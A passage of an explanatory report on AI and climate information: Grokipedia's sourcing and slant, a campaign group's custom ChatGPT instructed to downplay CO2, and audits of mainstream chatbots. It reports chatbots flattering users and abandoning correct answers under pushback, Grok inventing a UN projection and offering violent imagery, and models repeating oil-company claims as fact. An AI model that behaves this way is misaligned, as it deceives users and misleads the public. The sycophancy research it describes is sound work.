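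Musk, however, has a business interest in low-carbon technology, because he runs Tesla, which sells large batteries for power grids as well as cars. CAAD found that Grokipedia's article on battery storage had 23 sources, compared with 125 in Wikipedia's, and that two of the 23 highlighted Tesla's leadership in the field. The article on Tesla relied overwhelmingly on the company's press releases. This favourable framing of a low-carbon business contrasts oddly with doubts about climate science. It could also be the result of careless sourcing, because a model searching for material about a company will find plenty that the company wrote.

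These descriptions are more than a year old. Grok appears to have rewritten the whole encyclopedia on 14 March 2026, and it has been making changes again since September. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two climate articles since the rewrite, so the contrarian section may have grown, shrunk or disappeared.

### Measuring the slant

Only the smallest of four academic comparisons, *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues, 2026), has a separate result for climate change. It compares articles downloaded from both encyclopedias in November and December 2025 on six subjects that divide Americans: abortion, cannabis, climate change, gender identity, gun control and immigration. A program trained on about 360,000 newspaper articles scored every sentence from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning).

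The Grokipedia and Wikipedia climate articles were both left of centre on average, but Grokipedia's was significantly further right. Its sentences also tended to cluster towards the two ends of the scale, as expected of a text that alternates between the consensus and its critics. Across the six subjects, the paired articles were more alike in their early sections than in their later ones, but Grokipedia placed right-leaning sentences nearer the top than Wikipedia did.

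The program compares sentences with the style and content of newspapers and does not check whether they are true. A statement that coal warms the planet might score as left-leaning because left-leaning papers print it more often, and a sentence about the cost of a carbon tax could move the score to the right without misleading anyone. The result supports CAAD's account of a change in emphasis, but it can't show that Grokipedia's climate article is less accurate.

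Triedman and Mantzarlis studied far more articles but did not report a result for climate. They collected 883,858 articles, nearly the whole encyclopedia, within three days of its launch. They split each article into short overlapping passages, used a language model to represent the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers, and measured how close those numbers were to Wikipedia's, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Articles with the Wikipedia notice averaged 0.90 and the others 0.77. The average was 0.73 for 2,056 articles on subjects that Wikipedia lists as controversial, and 93% of those had no notice.

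In a random sample of 30,000 articles, Grok had mostly adapted the entries on technology and biology directly from Wikipedia, but it had more often rewritten the highest-quality articles. Wikipedia's editors have given the site's climate change article their top rating, so in 2025 Grokipedia probably had a heavily rewritten main article on climate change and many technical climate entries close to the originals.

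The sources changed more than the wording did. Triedman and Mantzarlis checked citations against the Wikipedia editors' list of rated sources, where "blacklisted" is one of the worst ratings. The Wikipedia figure for controversial articles, in the last row below, comes from DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*.

| Measure, October 2025 | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
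| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles that cite a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Controversial articles that cite a blacklisted source | 2.0% | 21.7% |

Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. But academic sites also made up 19 of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains, compared with two of Wikipedia's. Grok seems to have gathered more sources of every kind and filtered them less.

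Judging a rival by Wikipedia's own list is somewhat circular, and Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells access to Wikipedia's data. The researchers therefore repeated the test with outside ratings of news sites and found a difference in the same direction. Domains with very low scores made up only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, but that was three times their share of Wikipedia's. Neither set of ratings covers most of the sources the two encyclopedias cite.

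*Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026), a study from Dublin, compared 17,790 of the 20,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles with their Grokipedia versions from November 2025. The pairs fell into two distinct groups on a score that combined eight measures of similarity, with 34% close to copies and 66% diverging. Among the diverged pairs, Grokipedia's articles were longer and much harder to read, normally requiring about 17 years of schooling, compared with 11 for Wikipedia's. Across the whole sample, Grokipedia had 20 references per 1,000 words and Wikipedia had 35.

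Mohammadi and Yasseri then scored the political leaning of the news outlets that each article cited. The diverging articles moved right on average, although many moved left, and Grokipedia's most-cited outlets were still mostly left-leaning. The largest rightward shifts were in religion, history, and literature and art. Climate was not one of the study's 14 subject areas, and the scores don't cover scientific papers and government reports, which matter most in a climate article.

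All of these studies used Grokipedia's first version. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) examined the second, in which articles on politicians had shrunk from about 15,500 words to 6,500. It compared 1,394 pairs of articles about people who served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023. Four models (Claude, DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok itself) rated each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against its subject to strongly biased in favour.

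The judges rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's. Every judge, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia. Grok's average score for the size of the bias was 0.42 for Grokipedia and 0.38 for Wikipedia. The positions of a politician's party on nine issues explained 22% of the variation in ratings of how Grokipedia treated politicians, compared with 6% for Wikipedia. The strongest effect was that Grokipedia favoured the economic right.

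The judge models differed in how readily they rated articles as neutral. Claude rated only a quarter of all the articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 87% neutral. Vlahos and colleagues did not check these ratings against those of human readers. The models' agreement on the direction of bias is more persuasive than any of the percentages, but it concerns only politicians and gives no direct evidence about climate.

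### Wikipedia's own biases

Some evidence supports Musk's complaint about Wikipedia. Mohammadi and Yasseri cite early research that found a modest left-wing slant, which weakened over time. In 2024 David Rozado found that Wikipedia's articles tended to use more negative language about public figures on the right than about those on the left. The judges in Vlahos and colleagues' study found Wikipedia somewhat more favorable to politicians with liberal positions on gay rights and immigration. Despite the errors he found in Grokipedia, Adair thinks it can add balance where an article needs it. He pointed out that Wikipedia's article about him contained no criticism of his work.

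Someone who doubts the consensus on climate change could argue that one side won the debate on Wikipedia by removing the other. In the early 2010s, after long disputes between editors and people who rejected climate science, Wikipedia barred many contributors from the subject. Editing of the main article fell sharply, and by CAAD's account the bans left gaps that volunteers began to repair only in 2018 and 2019. They rewrote the core articles to match the IPCC's reports and nearly doubled the main article's citations.

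The charge would be serious for an article about a politician, where no outside standard can settle what is fair. The IPCC's assessments provide such a standard for the cause of warming. When volunteers checked 143 climate change articles in Wikipedia's other languages in 2022, they found outdated science or misinformation in about 50, and corrected or removed most of it. Wikipedia's known errors on climate therefore include the kind of claim that its critics want it to present as a second opinion.

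Outsiders can document Wikipedia's biases largely because the site keeps its records open. Grokipedia's records are less dependable. DiResta and Robertson compared its public log with the Tow Center's copy and found that, after the rewrite in March, the log listed as "rejected" many suggestions that Grok had accepted, even where the new wording was still in the article. Readers therefore could not rely on the log to find out when a contrarian passage entered the climate article or who had requested it.

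### From Grokipedia into other chatbots

Few people read Grokipedia compared with Wikipedia. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated that it had 6.7 million visits in June 2026. But its text can reach more people when other companies' chatbots retrieve it. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* describes tests by the Guardian in January 2026 in which ChatGPT drew on Grokipedia for answers about an Iranian telecommunications company and about Richard Evans, a British historian who was an expert witness in a libel case over Holocaust denial.

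The fullest count comes from Ahrefs, a company that sells tools for tracking search results. In March 2026 it found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in the answers of AI systems, most of them in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, roughly 70 times as many. It is not clear from the count how many of those answers concerned climate, or whether the chatbots repeated anything false. But the citations show that xAI's editorial choices can reach people who have never used Grok, through companies that had no part in those choices. From April to September, those chatbots were citing Grokipedia articles that nobody was correcting.

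Grokipedia could also affect AI models' climate answers through their training data. Triedman and Mantzarlis have published their copy of Grokipedia as a free dataset, which makes it easier to study and to train on. Even a modest amount of false balance in the training text could matter, because post-training can then amplify it more easily. Nobody has yet measured whether Grokipedia has changed any model's climate answers in this way.

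Grok has already used some of its own output as a source. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations in Grokipedia to conversations with Grok that users had shared on X. One of these citations supports a sentence about a food contamination scandal in the article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium. The user had begun the cited conversation by asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him, and Grok's reply ended with a warning that some of its findings were speculative.

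## A campaign group's custom chatbot in Canadian town councils

Unlike xAI, the small Canadian campaign group KICLEI has no model of its own. It built a chatbot called the Canadian Civic Advisor by adding instructions and documents to OpenAI's ChatGPT. In this case the operator, rather than the model's developer, steered the chatbot.

Maggie Hope Braun, an activist in the 2022 Freedom Convoy protests, founded KICLEI in 2023 to persuade towns and cities to leave Partners for Climate Protection, a voluntary net-zero programme. More than 500 municipalities belong to the programme, which takes them through five steps, from counting their emissions to reporting on the results of a climate plan. The Federation of Canadian Municipalities runs it with ICLEI Canada, the national office of an international network of local governments. KICLEI's name is a play on ICLEI's and is short for "Kicking International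 Council out of Local Environmental Initiatives". Braun objects to ICLEI's ties to the United Nations and argues that councils take on costly commitments without consulting residents.

### What KICLEI told the chatbot

White (2025), in *A weaponized AI chatbot is flooding city councils with climate misinformation*, describes the chatbot's internal instructions, which the news site Canada's National Observer obtained. KICLEI told the chatbot to "de-emphasize the climate catastrophe narrative", focus on "real pollution, not CO2", and use a moderate tone that would encourage "diplomacy and mutual understanding". Tumbler RidgeLines' *Final Thought*, a local newspaper column, quotes some arguments KICLEI supplied, such as "CO₂ isn't harmful to humans in normal amounts and is needed by plants".

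This is better evidence of intent than anyone has found for Grok's climate answers. The instructions mention climate, and the founder of the group that wrote them stands by them. Braun (2025) quoted the National Observer's description of the instructions in *Enough. Who's Really Flooding Canada's Councils with Misinformation?* and called it "the definition of engaged citizenship".

Suppose a resident asks the Canadian Civic Advisor for a letter urging the council in Peterborough, Ontario, to leave the programme. (Braun shared the chatbot's reply to this request on Facebook.) The ordinary ChatGPT would probably write one too, because people often ask it for persuasive letters, but it would have to find its own reasons, perhaps the cost of a climate plan or the demands on a small staff. The Canadian Civic Advisor also runs on ChatGPT, but KICLEI's system prompt and documents supply the reasons,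 so its letter is much more likely to play down CO₂, even if the resident has no opinion about CO₂.

Customizing the chatbot doesn't change the underlying model or the answers other people get from ChatGPT. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the letters that the custom chatbot and standard ChatGPT write when given the same requests.

Some of the arguments KICLEI supplied are true but misleading. CO₂ is harmless to breathe at normal concentrations, but that doesn't affect how much heat it traps. KICLEI also gave the chatbot the argument that "Cutting CO₂ in one small town or city won't significantly affect global emissions." That is true of each small town, but together they emit a great deal.

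The documents a chatbot is given matter as much as its instructions. White reports that KICLEI gave the latest version of its chatbot the group's "scientific positions" and its posts from the newsletter site Substack. One KICLEI report cited Andrew Lacis, an atmospheric scientist at NASA, to argue that the diminishing effect of CO₂ casts doubt on catastrophic warming. Lacis called this "disinformation". The same report cited Kevin Trenberth, of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, for the claim that water vapour influences temperature far more than CO₂ does. Trenberth replied that water vapour is a feedback, "not a cause or primary driver". Braun called the scientists' objections a "disagreement over interpretation".

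Arithmetic settles part of the dispute with Lacis. KICLEI's *Frequently Asked Questions* correctly describes the effect of CO₂ as logarithmic, but wrongly adds that each doubling therefore has a diminishing impact. In a logarithmic relationship, each extra tonne adds a little less warming than the one before, but each doubling adds the same amount. By KICLEI's own figures, CO₂ has risen from about 280 parts per million before industrialisation to 420 today. That rise of 140 produces about 58% of the warming from a full doubling. Another 140 would produce the remaining 42%, or about 70% as much warming as the first 140.

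The same page contains an arithmetic error. KICLEI multiplies 4%, its figure for the human share of CO₂ in the air, by 1.6%, Canada's share of human emissions, and gets 0.0006%. The correct product is 0.064%, about a hundred times larger. The 4% is also wrong, because a rise from 280 to 420 parts per million means a third of today's CO₂ has been added since industrialisation. A chatbot that accurately summarised material like this would still misinform its users.

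### The "0.3 per cent consensus"

In March 2024 Braun addressed the council of Thorold, a city in Ontario's Niagara region. She claimed there was only a 0.3% consensus among climate scientists that humans are the main driver of climate change.

The figure comes from a dispute over the same 2013 study that Grokipedia's climate article attacked, led by John Cook, an expert on climate misinformation now at the University of Melbourne. Cook's team read the abstracts of 11,944 climate papers. About two-thirds took no position on the cause of warming, as one would expect of papers about sea ice or crop yields. Of the other 4,000 or so, 97% endorsed human-caused warming, explicitly or by implication.

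David Legates and colleagues reanalysed the same abstracts later that year. They counted only those that explicitly said humans had caused most of the recent warming, and found 41. They divided this by all 11,944 abstracts, including the thousands that took no position, and got 0.3%. Dividing by the 4,000 that took a position would have given 1%, so most of the drop from 97% comes from the strict wording they required. Their count excludes a paper that assumes human-caused warming and studies its effects.

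Cook told White that by this method there would be "zero per cent consensus that the Earth is revolving around the Sun", and called KICLEI's use of the figure "a gross misrepresentation of our work". KICLEI replies that both percentages are "technically accurate" and measure different things. It has a point about the 97%, which includes papers that don't state how much of the warming people caused. But Legates and colleagues had counted abstracts that contained a particular statement, and in Thorold Braun presented their result as the level of agreement among scientists. The later review by Lynas, Houlton and Perry put agreement in the research literature above 99%.

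Braun delivered this figure herself, and it did not originate with the chatbot. But the chatbot makes such claims easy to repeat. A resident who has never heard of Cook or Legates could ask it for a three-minute speech and get a polished one that includes the 0.3% figure, although White gives no example of that happening.

### The emails and the votes

KICLEI says it has emailed thousands of councillors in more than 500 municipalities, which would be roughly the programme's whole membership. Braun has said that 8,000 elected officials receive its reports. Screenshots of its database show addresses for mayors, councillors and clerks across the country. By May 2025 the group had published 172 Substack posts in just over a year and sent them to councillors. At least 14 municipalities had received a presentation. KICLEI's *Climate Action or Global Marketing Scheme?* explains that the group also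 offers a ready-made resolution to councils that want to leave the programme.

It is not known how much of this the chatbot wrote. Margo Sheppard, a councillor in Fredericton, New Brunswick, became suspicious in October 2024 because there were so many emails and they were so well crafted, but she was surprised to learn that KICLEI used AI. She told White, "I wouldn't know how to detect it."

Thorold's council voted 7 to 1 on 18 June 2024 to leave the programme, and a packed chamber applauded, according to The Pointer's *A Niagara city bows to climate deniers & conspiracy theories* (2024). Councillor Jim Handley, who introduced the motion and appeared on Facebook as a KICLEI member, called the group's role "instrumental" and Braun a "catalyst" for his own thinking. KICLEI said in *Local Voices, Canadian Choices* (2025) that its reports and presentations had contributed to the decision.

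None of that separates the chatbot's effect from other influences. ThoroldToday reported that the council was adopting a recommendation from its own staff. Handley and a fellow councillor had been pressing for withdrawal, and every delegate who spoke that evening favoured leaving. According to Braun's timeline, a resident first addressed the council in February 2023, nine months before OpenAI let ordinary users build customised versions of ChatGPT. She also lists a petition, more than 50 residents in the room and a poor presentation by the Federation of Canadian Municipalities. Anonymous oil and gas advertisements had also targeted the town. When Handley explained how other places could repeat the result, he said "You gotta find one city councillor that's on your side" and did not mention software.

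Lethbridge, Alberta, voted on 13 May 2025 to halve its 2030 target for cutting emissions from the city's own operations. A KICLEI member had given a presentation and constituents had sent coordinated emails, but the council was also considering an unrelated staff recommendation. In Tiny Township, Ontario, a KICLEI speaker called the programme's costs "unsustainable". The council ordered a review, which found that the township was paying $12,700 a year. KICLEI estimates that completing all five steps would cost between $8 million and $212 million. The $12,700 covers only taking part, while KICLEI's estimate includes carrying out a climate plan, which can cost far more. A councillor who heard only the estimate could easily mistake it for the cost of taking part.

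The council of Cochrane, another Alberta town, voted instead to stay in the climate program on 23 June 2025, the same day KICLEI published an open letter to it. *Alberta town bucks misinformation and stands by climate program* reports that the mayor, Jeff Genung, said he did not like the precedent that leaving would set.

Even a full list of votes would not show how much the chatbot influenced them. KICLEI emailed almost every member of the programme, so there are few uncontacted councils for comparison. Councils that hosted a presentation probably differ from the rest, because a town with an active KICLEI supporter may already have been more likely to leave. Persuasion experiments don't measure this influence either. Lin's *Closing the Regulatory Gap* describes a Canadian experiment in which voters talked to a chatbot themselves, whereas councillors only read or hear what KICLEI's chatbot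 helped someone else write.

### "Democracy in action"

Braun described the chatbot to White as "democracy in action", a tool that helps worried citizens understand local policy and write respectful letters. In her September 2025 reply, she wrote that "No chatbot cast a vote" and that everyday Canadians can now "write well, speak clearly, and push back". She compared her volunteers with a newsroom with a $2.8 million budget, and disclosed that she had used ChatGPT to polish her post.

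Much of this is fair. Campaign groups have handed out template letters and talking points for generations, and groups that favour climate action use AI too. Residents are entitled to argue that a programme costs too much or gives outsiders too much influence, and the IPCC has no authority on those policy questions. A tool that drafts a clear letter also helps residents who have no staff or don't write well.

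Braun is less convincing when she likens KICLEI's use of AI to a grammar checker. KICLEI's *Research & Communication Tool* presents the Canadian Civic Advisor as a guide to a whole campaign, with prompts for gathering documents and confirming hearing dates, then for writing reports on a town's climate plan, and finally for producing petitions, campaign webpages and scripts for speakers. If residents used the chatbot that way, it contributed to what councillors heard, regardless of who spoke.

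The chatbot can also make a coordinated campaign harder to recognise than template letters do. A councillor who gets forty identical letters knows that one group wrote them and can weigh them accordingly, but a chatbot can give each of forty residents a different letter built on the same supplied arguments. Shane Gunster, who studies environmental communication at Simon Fraser University, told White that such messages can be tailored to a particular region, person or set of values, and that AI "enables the cost of misinformation to come close to zero". KICLEI is open about the tool's purpose on its website, so residents who use it are unlikely to mistake it for a neutral adviser, but the councillors who receive their letters get no such notice.

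Checking the claims is still slow, and recipients do most of it. Local officials in Simcoe County, Ontario, described the group's correspondence in late 2024 as a "firehose". Sheppard tried to block the emails, but the city solicitor advised that the city could not filter them. She then reported them as spam to Canada's telecommunications regulator and got no response. Braun says the group's outreach is opt-in and that recipients can unsubscribe, which seems to conflict with Sheppard's account.

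The main problem is that KICLEI supplied false or misleading science along with its policy arguments and asked for both to be written in a tone that makes them hard to tell apart. Its use of AI and its political aim matter less. A chatbot that told residents to ask what a climate plan would cost, and gave them correct figures, would be ordinary advocacy with better tools.

### Money and OpenAI's rules

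KICLEI says private citizens fund it entirely through memberships and donations, and it takes no money from political parties, governments or corporations. No outsider seems to have checked this. In 2025 KICLEI described itself as "not yet formally structured", so there may be no accounts to inspect. White reports no connection between the group and the anonymous advertisements in Thorold. On the available evidence, the motive is political, and a commercial motive is possible but not shown.

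OpenAI's published rules appear to prohibit such a tool. In a January 2024 statement about that year's elections, the company said it did not allow people to build applications for political campaigning and lobbying, because it was still working out how effective its tools were at personalised persuasion. When it rewrote its usage policies in October 2025, it again prohibited both. A chatbot that drafts petitions and speeches asking a council to leave a programme is being used for lobbying in the everyday sense. Braun could answer that lobbying laws usually cover people who are paid to lobby, and that residents writing to their own councillors are not lobbying.

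A rule also has little effect unless the developer enforces it. OpenAI could in principle train its models to refuse to present the 0.3% figure as the state of climate science, even if an operator asks them to. It could also remove the customised version. Neither White's investigation nor Braun's September reply mentions any action by OpenAI, so it is unclear whether the company ever reviewed the tool.

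Little seems to have been published about KICLEI in 2026, so it is unclear whether the Canadian Civic Advisor is still in use. The organisations it campaigned against have focused on preparing councils. ICLEI Canada publishes answers for local governments facing campaigns to pull them out of climate programmes, and the *Toolkit* from the Green Municipal Fund, which the Federation of Canadian Municipalities runs, includes guidance on misinformation and AI. In autumn 2025 Canada's National Observer launched Civic Searchlight, a free tool for journalists and researchers. Centre for Civic Governance (2025) reported that within a month the tool had foiled a misinformation campaign that nearly persuaded one council to abandon its net-zero programme.

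## What independent tests of mainstream chatbots found

Nobody has found an instruction telling ChatGPT, Gemini or Meta AI to slant its climate answers, as White did for KICLEI's chatbot. Most of what outsiders know about these general-purpose systems comes from audits, in which people outside the company ask a chatbot set questions and score its answers.

In the audits published so far, mainstream chatbots usually got the basic science right. They did worse on questions about particular oil companies, and much worse when the user disagreed with them. Some models also exaggerate the effects of climate change, so not all the errors downplay it.

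### Questions about oil companies

In 2024, Global Witness, a campaign group that investigates environmental and human rights abuses, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI about climate change, oil and gas companies, and COP29, that year's United Nations climate conference. None of the four denied climate change outright, Ava Lee of Global Witness wrote in *The profitable business of climate disinformation*, published by Development and Cooperation. But they often quoted directly from oil companies' websites and press releases. Meta AI said TotalEnergies' "commitment to sustainability" was "evident" and described BP as "working towards helping the world reach net zero". Grok, in its "fun mode", compared Shell's role at climate conferences to "inviting Dracula to a blood drive".

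Global Witness' *Greenwashing and bothsidesism in AI chatbot answers about fossil fuels' role* judges the answers against the group's own conclusion, faulting the chatbots for failing to reflect fossil fuel companies' "complicity in the climate crisis". The group also objected that chatbots gave the companies' accounts of their climate efforts the same weight as criticism of them, according to a Sustainable Views article that hatrack (2025) reposted on a forum in *AI Vital To Our Future*.

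The forecasts by Exxon's scientists are on record, but whether a company is complicit is a judgement, so a chatbot that reports both the company's case and its critics' isn't necessarily misleading anyone. It should at least attribute the company's claims to the company, though, and Meta AI presented TotalEnergies' claim as fact. Neither account gives the share of answers with this fault, so the test provides examples of it but doesn't show how common it is.

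The most likely cause is that a search for TotalEnergies and sustainability returns many of the company's own pages. A model that summarises them will describe the company favourably, even without a deal between the company and the chatbot's developer. Sasha Luccioni of the AI platform Hugging Face told Sustainable Views that a small climate chatbot could be made reliable by training it only on chosen sources such as IPCC reports. That would help with the science, but the IPCC doesn't assess individual oil companies.

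According to *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026), a 2025 study by van der Ven and colleagues found that chatbots preferred incremental and technocratic solutions to environmental problems and avoided holding powerful economic actors responsible. The Daily Climate reported the preference for incremental solutions under the headline *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action*.

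Informed people disagree about whether small steps or sweeping change would work better, so the preference for small steps isn't a factual error like misstating the cause of warming. It becomes a slant if a user asks for the full range of options and gets only the mild ones. This preference would suit an AI company with large industrial customers, but it would also result from training on government and corporate documents, most of which propose mild measures. Kunkel and colleagues raise a similar concern that models trained mainly on historical data reproduce established views.

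### The same questions from two users

During the COP30 conference in November 2025, Global Witness tested whether a chatbot's climate answers change with what the user has said about other subjects. The investigators invented two users, named in The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025) as April Peters and Harry Smith, who introduced themselves without mentioning climate. April said she liked scientists, had supported lockdown, and trusted institutions and mainstream media. Harry said he disliked scientists, thought Covid-19 wasn't real and vaccines were dangerous, and preferred to get his information from online influencers. Global Witness' *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025) gives the full script.

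Each user then asked ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI the same seven questions in the same order, from unused accounts and a clean browser. The questions included whether to worry more about climate or the economy, whom to trust on climate, and whether oil and gas companies should be at COP30. Two were requests for social media posts that would get "a lot of engagement".

April got reasonable answers from all three chatbots, and Meta AI gave Harry much the same ones. ChatGPT described the scientific consensus to Harry, then listed some sceptics among "voices that require caution" and warned that the broader scientific community disputes many of their claims. It was less careful elsewhere, listing "is the sky getting warmer" among the questions in the background of the conference.

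Grok changed the most. It called the climate crisis "uncertain", questioned whether someone was manipulating climate data, and told Harry he would "feel policy pain long before any weather pain". It also said the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had projected that net zero would cause a 15% calorie shortfall by 2030. Global Witness searched for this projection and could not find it. When Harry asked for a post, Grok drafted one with the hashtag #ClimateScam and offered to "intensify with more violent imagery".

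Part of the contrast comes from the script. Harry introduces himself by saying he prefers "online influencers who I can trust to tell me the truth", and in the third question he asks for people "who I can trust to tell me the truth about climate". A chatbot that replied with a list of influencers was doing roughly what he had asked, but nothing in the script called for an invented UN projection. The investigators also appear to have asked each question only once, which gives 42 main answers across the two users and three chatbots. That is too few to estimate how often Grok behaves like this.

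Grok told Harry it had chosen its "truth-tellers" by how often they were "amplified in sceptic circles right now". If so, it probably took the names from posts on X, although a chatbot's account of how it works is poor evidence. Neither xAI nor OpenAI replied to Global Witness.

Meta AI produced both of the flattering descriptions of oil companies that Lee quotes from the 2024 test. A year later, of the three chatbots, it changed its answers least in response to a user's politics. A chatbot that doesn't adjust its answers to a user's politics can evidently still repeat a press release, so an audit that checks for one of these faults can miss the other.

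### "Can we trust AI on climate information?"

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, and University College London (UCL) presented a much larger audit at COP31 in Antalya, Türkiye, on 16 November 2026. The audit is titled "Can we trust AI on climate information?" (Das, 2026, *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*). The researchers tested up to 33 models on nine climate and environmental datasets, two of them new (Kitson, 2026, *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*). They also tested five of the models in 13 languages, and 15 on how they respond to a user who objects.

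The models did well on facts and badly on some kinds of reasoning. The scores below come from the Ukrainian report *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (Global Issues and InternetUA, 2026).

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer textbook-style climate questions | 88–96% (best models) |
| Judge the effect of one policy, such as a coal tax, on the temperature in 2100 | Up to 94.5% |
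| Decide whether a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a scientific claim | 71–77% (best models) |
| Decide whether two policies together achieve more, less or the same as their separate effects | 33.8% (average; guessing gives 33.3%) |

Heath (2026) reports in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that climate scientists also judged the models' longer explanations comparable to PhD-level work.

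The researchers checked answers to 656 policy questions against En-ROADS, a climate simulator from the nonprofit Climate Interactive and the MIT Sloan School of Management. Questions about pairs of policies are hard because the policies overlap. A carbon price can't cut emissions that a coal tax has already removed, so adding the two effects overstates the total. A wrong answer here means only that the model's answer differed from the simulator's, which depends on its own assumptions. Still, a voter who asks which combination of policies would work best could get a fluent answer that is no better than a guess.

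Accuracy also varied by language, averaging 88.6% in English, with similar scores in Spanish, French and Portuguese, but only 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. Answers in Swahili were therefore wrong almost twice as often as answers in English (21.7% compared with 11.4%). Companies probably don't intend this gap. The immediate cause is the smaller amount of text in those languages, but commercial priorities may play a part, since developers have more reason to spend money on languages with many paying customers. The report recommends that companies invest more in local datasets.

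### What happened when users objected

In the study's sycophancy test, the researchers challenged answers that the 15 models had got right, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by presenting fabricated evidence. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Every model conceded on some answers, and the researchers got some models to endorse the claim that CO₂ is not the main driver of climate change.

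About 80% of the concessions came at the first objection. Some news reports have misstated this figure. Kitson reports that eight out of ten models changed their responses after mild disagreement, and Leona Verdadero, UNESCO's lead author, told UN News that a model can reverse its answer in "eight out of 10 of these cases". If models had abandoned 80% of their correct answers at the first objection, accuracy would have dropped from around 90% to around 18%, far more than the researchers measured. The 80% must therefore be a share of the concessions, as Das and Global Issues report.

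If 80% of a 31-to-35-point fall comes at the first objection, then an ordinary user who says only "I don't think that's right" might see a fall of roughly 25 to 28 points. The false credentials and invented studies add the rest, so a user needs no skill at persuasion to cause most of the fall.

Some of the fall may have nothing to do with pressure. Models sometimes change an answer when asked the same question again, and *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) points out that several earlier studies had no pressure-free control to measure this. News accounts of the UNESCO study don't mention one either. But this effect could not account for most of a 31-point fall. If a model had a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, and researchers repeated only the questions it got right, it would get 10% of them wrong the second time. Real errors cluster on hard questions, so the true effect would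 be smaller.

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) conclude in *SPINE* that tests of only a few turns underestimate sycophancy. They had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user and adapt its arguments for up to 25 turns. This matters for climate arguments on social media, which can go on for a very long time.

*EcoEval*, an earlier audit by Lechtenbörger, Pataranutaporn and Maes for a 2025 conference workshop, found less sycophancy on climate questions. The researchers asked eight commercial models for climate figures, such as the concentration of CO₂ in 2024, then asked again while claiming to believe a wrong number. Models moved towards the user's number in 32% of replies when that number was half the true value, 19% when it was double and 11% when it had the wrong sign.

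In a second test, the simulated user objected after the model had answered. Models gave a sycophantic reply in 8% of 180 conversations when the user said only "I don't think that is true", and in 23% when the user stated a figure twice the correct one. In one conversation, Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model, correctly said that the oceans had absorbed about 93% of the heat the planet gained between 1971 and 2010. When the user replied that the answer was 180, the model produced several lines of meaningless arithmetic and concluded that "180% seems to be correct", which is impossible because the oceans cannot absorb more heat than the whole planet gained.

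The 8% is far below the drop of about 25 points that one objection seems to cause in the UNESCO study, and the two results are hard to reconcile. The studies used different questions, models and scoring. Lechtenbörger and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini grade the replies, although it was one of the more sycophantic models they tested. The kind of question clearly matters too, since every model still scored at least 90% on 20 simple either-or questions when the user stated a wrong belief. People rarely remember exact climate figures but have opinions about whether CO₂ is to blame, so either-or questions may be closer to what the public asks.

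### How training on approval produces agreement

The raters whose choices guide post-training often prefer replies that agree with the user. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) cites two earlier studies as showing that this training encourages models to agree with users who are wrong. It also cites a test covering mathematics, science and common sense in which leading models gave in to the user 58% of the time.

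Which reply raters prefer depends largely on whether they can check the facts. Suppose a user wrongly objects that volcanoes emit more CO₂ than people do, and raters compare a reply that concedes the point with one that doesn't. Assume that raters who know the answer pick the correct reply 80% of the time, and those who don't know pick the conceding reply 80% of the time. The conceding reply then wins 44% of comparisons if 60% of raters know the answer, and 56% if only 40% know.

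The formula in the first section turns this modest difference into a large one. If a model conceded 10% of the time before post-training and β were 0.1, the better-informed raters would cut its concessions to about 1%, while the less-informed raters would raise them to about 55%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a company could end up with a sycophantic model by saving money on expert raters.

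Raters' knowledge may also help explain differences between languages. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that measures against sycophancy in newer models seemed to work better in English and other well-resourced languages, while prompts in Arabic still drew more agreement. This could happen because a company employs fewer expert raters in Arabic or because it runs fewer tests in that language.

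A model may give in to a user even when its written reasoning contains the correct answer. Tang and colleagues examined the reasoning that some models write out before they reply, and found the correct position still there in 50% to 89% of the concessions they analysed. Training on more climate data would do little to prevent such concessions, because the fault lies in how the model responds to the user.

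### Is there a commercial motive?

Chatbot companies need users to return, and someone corrected about global warming may prefer a rival's product. Companies therefore have a reason to tolerate sycophancy. Verdadero describes models as "incentivised to agree with their user", and Lechtenbörger and colleagues urge developers to put factual accuracy ahead of "customer satisfaction". These are reasonable inferences from the models' behaviour, but neither UNESCO nor the EcoEval team offers evidence of a decision inside a company.

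The best evidence of that kind comes from outside climate. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because users in its trials liked it. The *New York Times* later reported that people in those trials were also more likely to return to the model daily.

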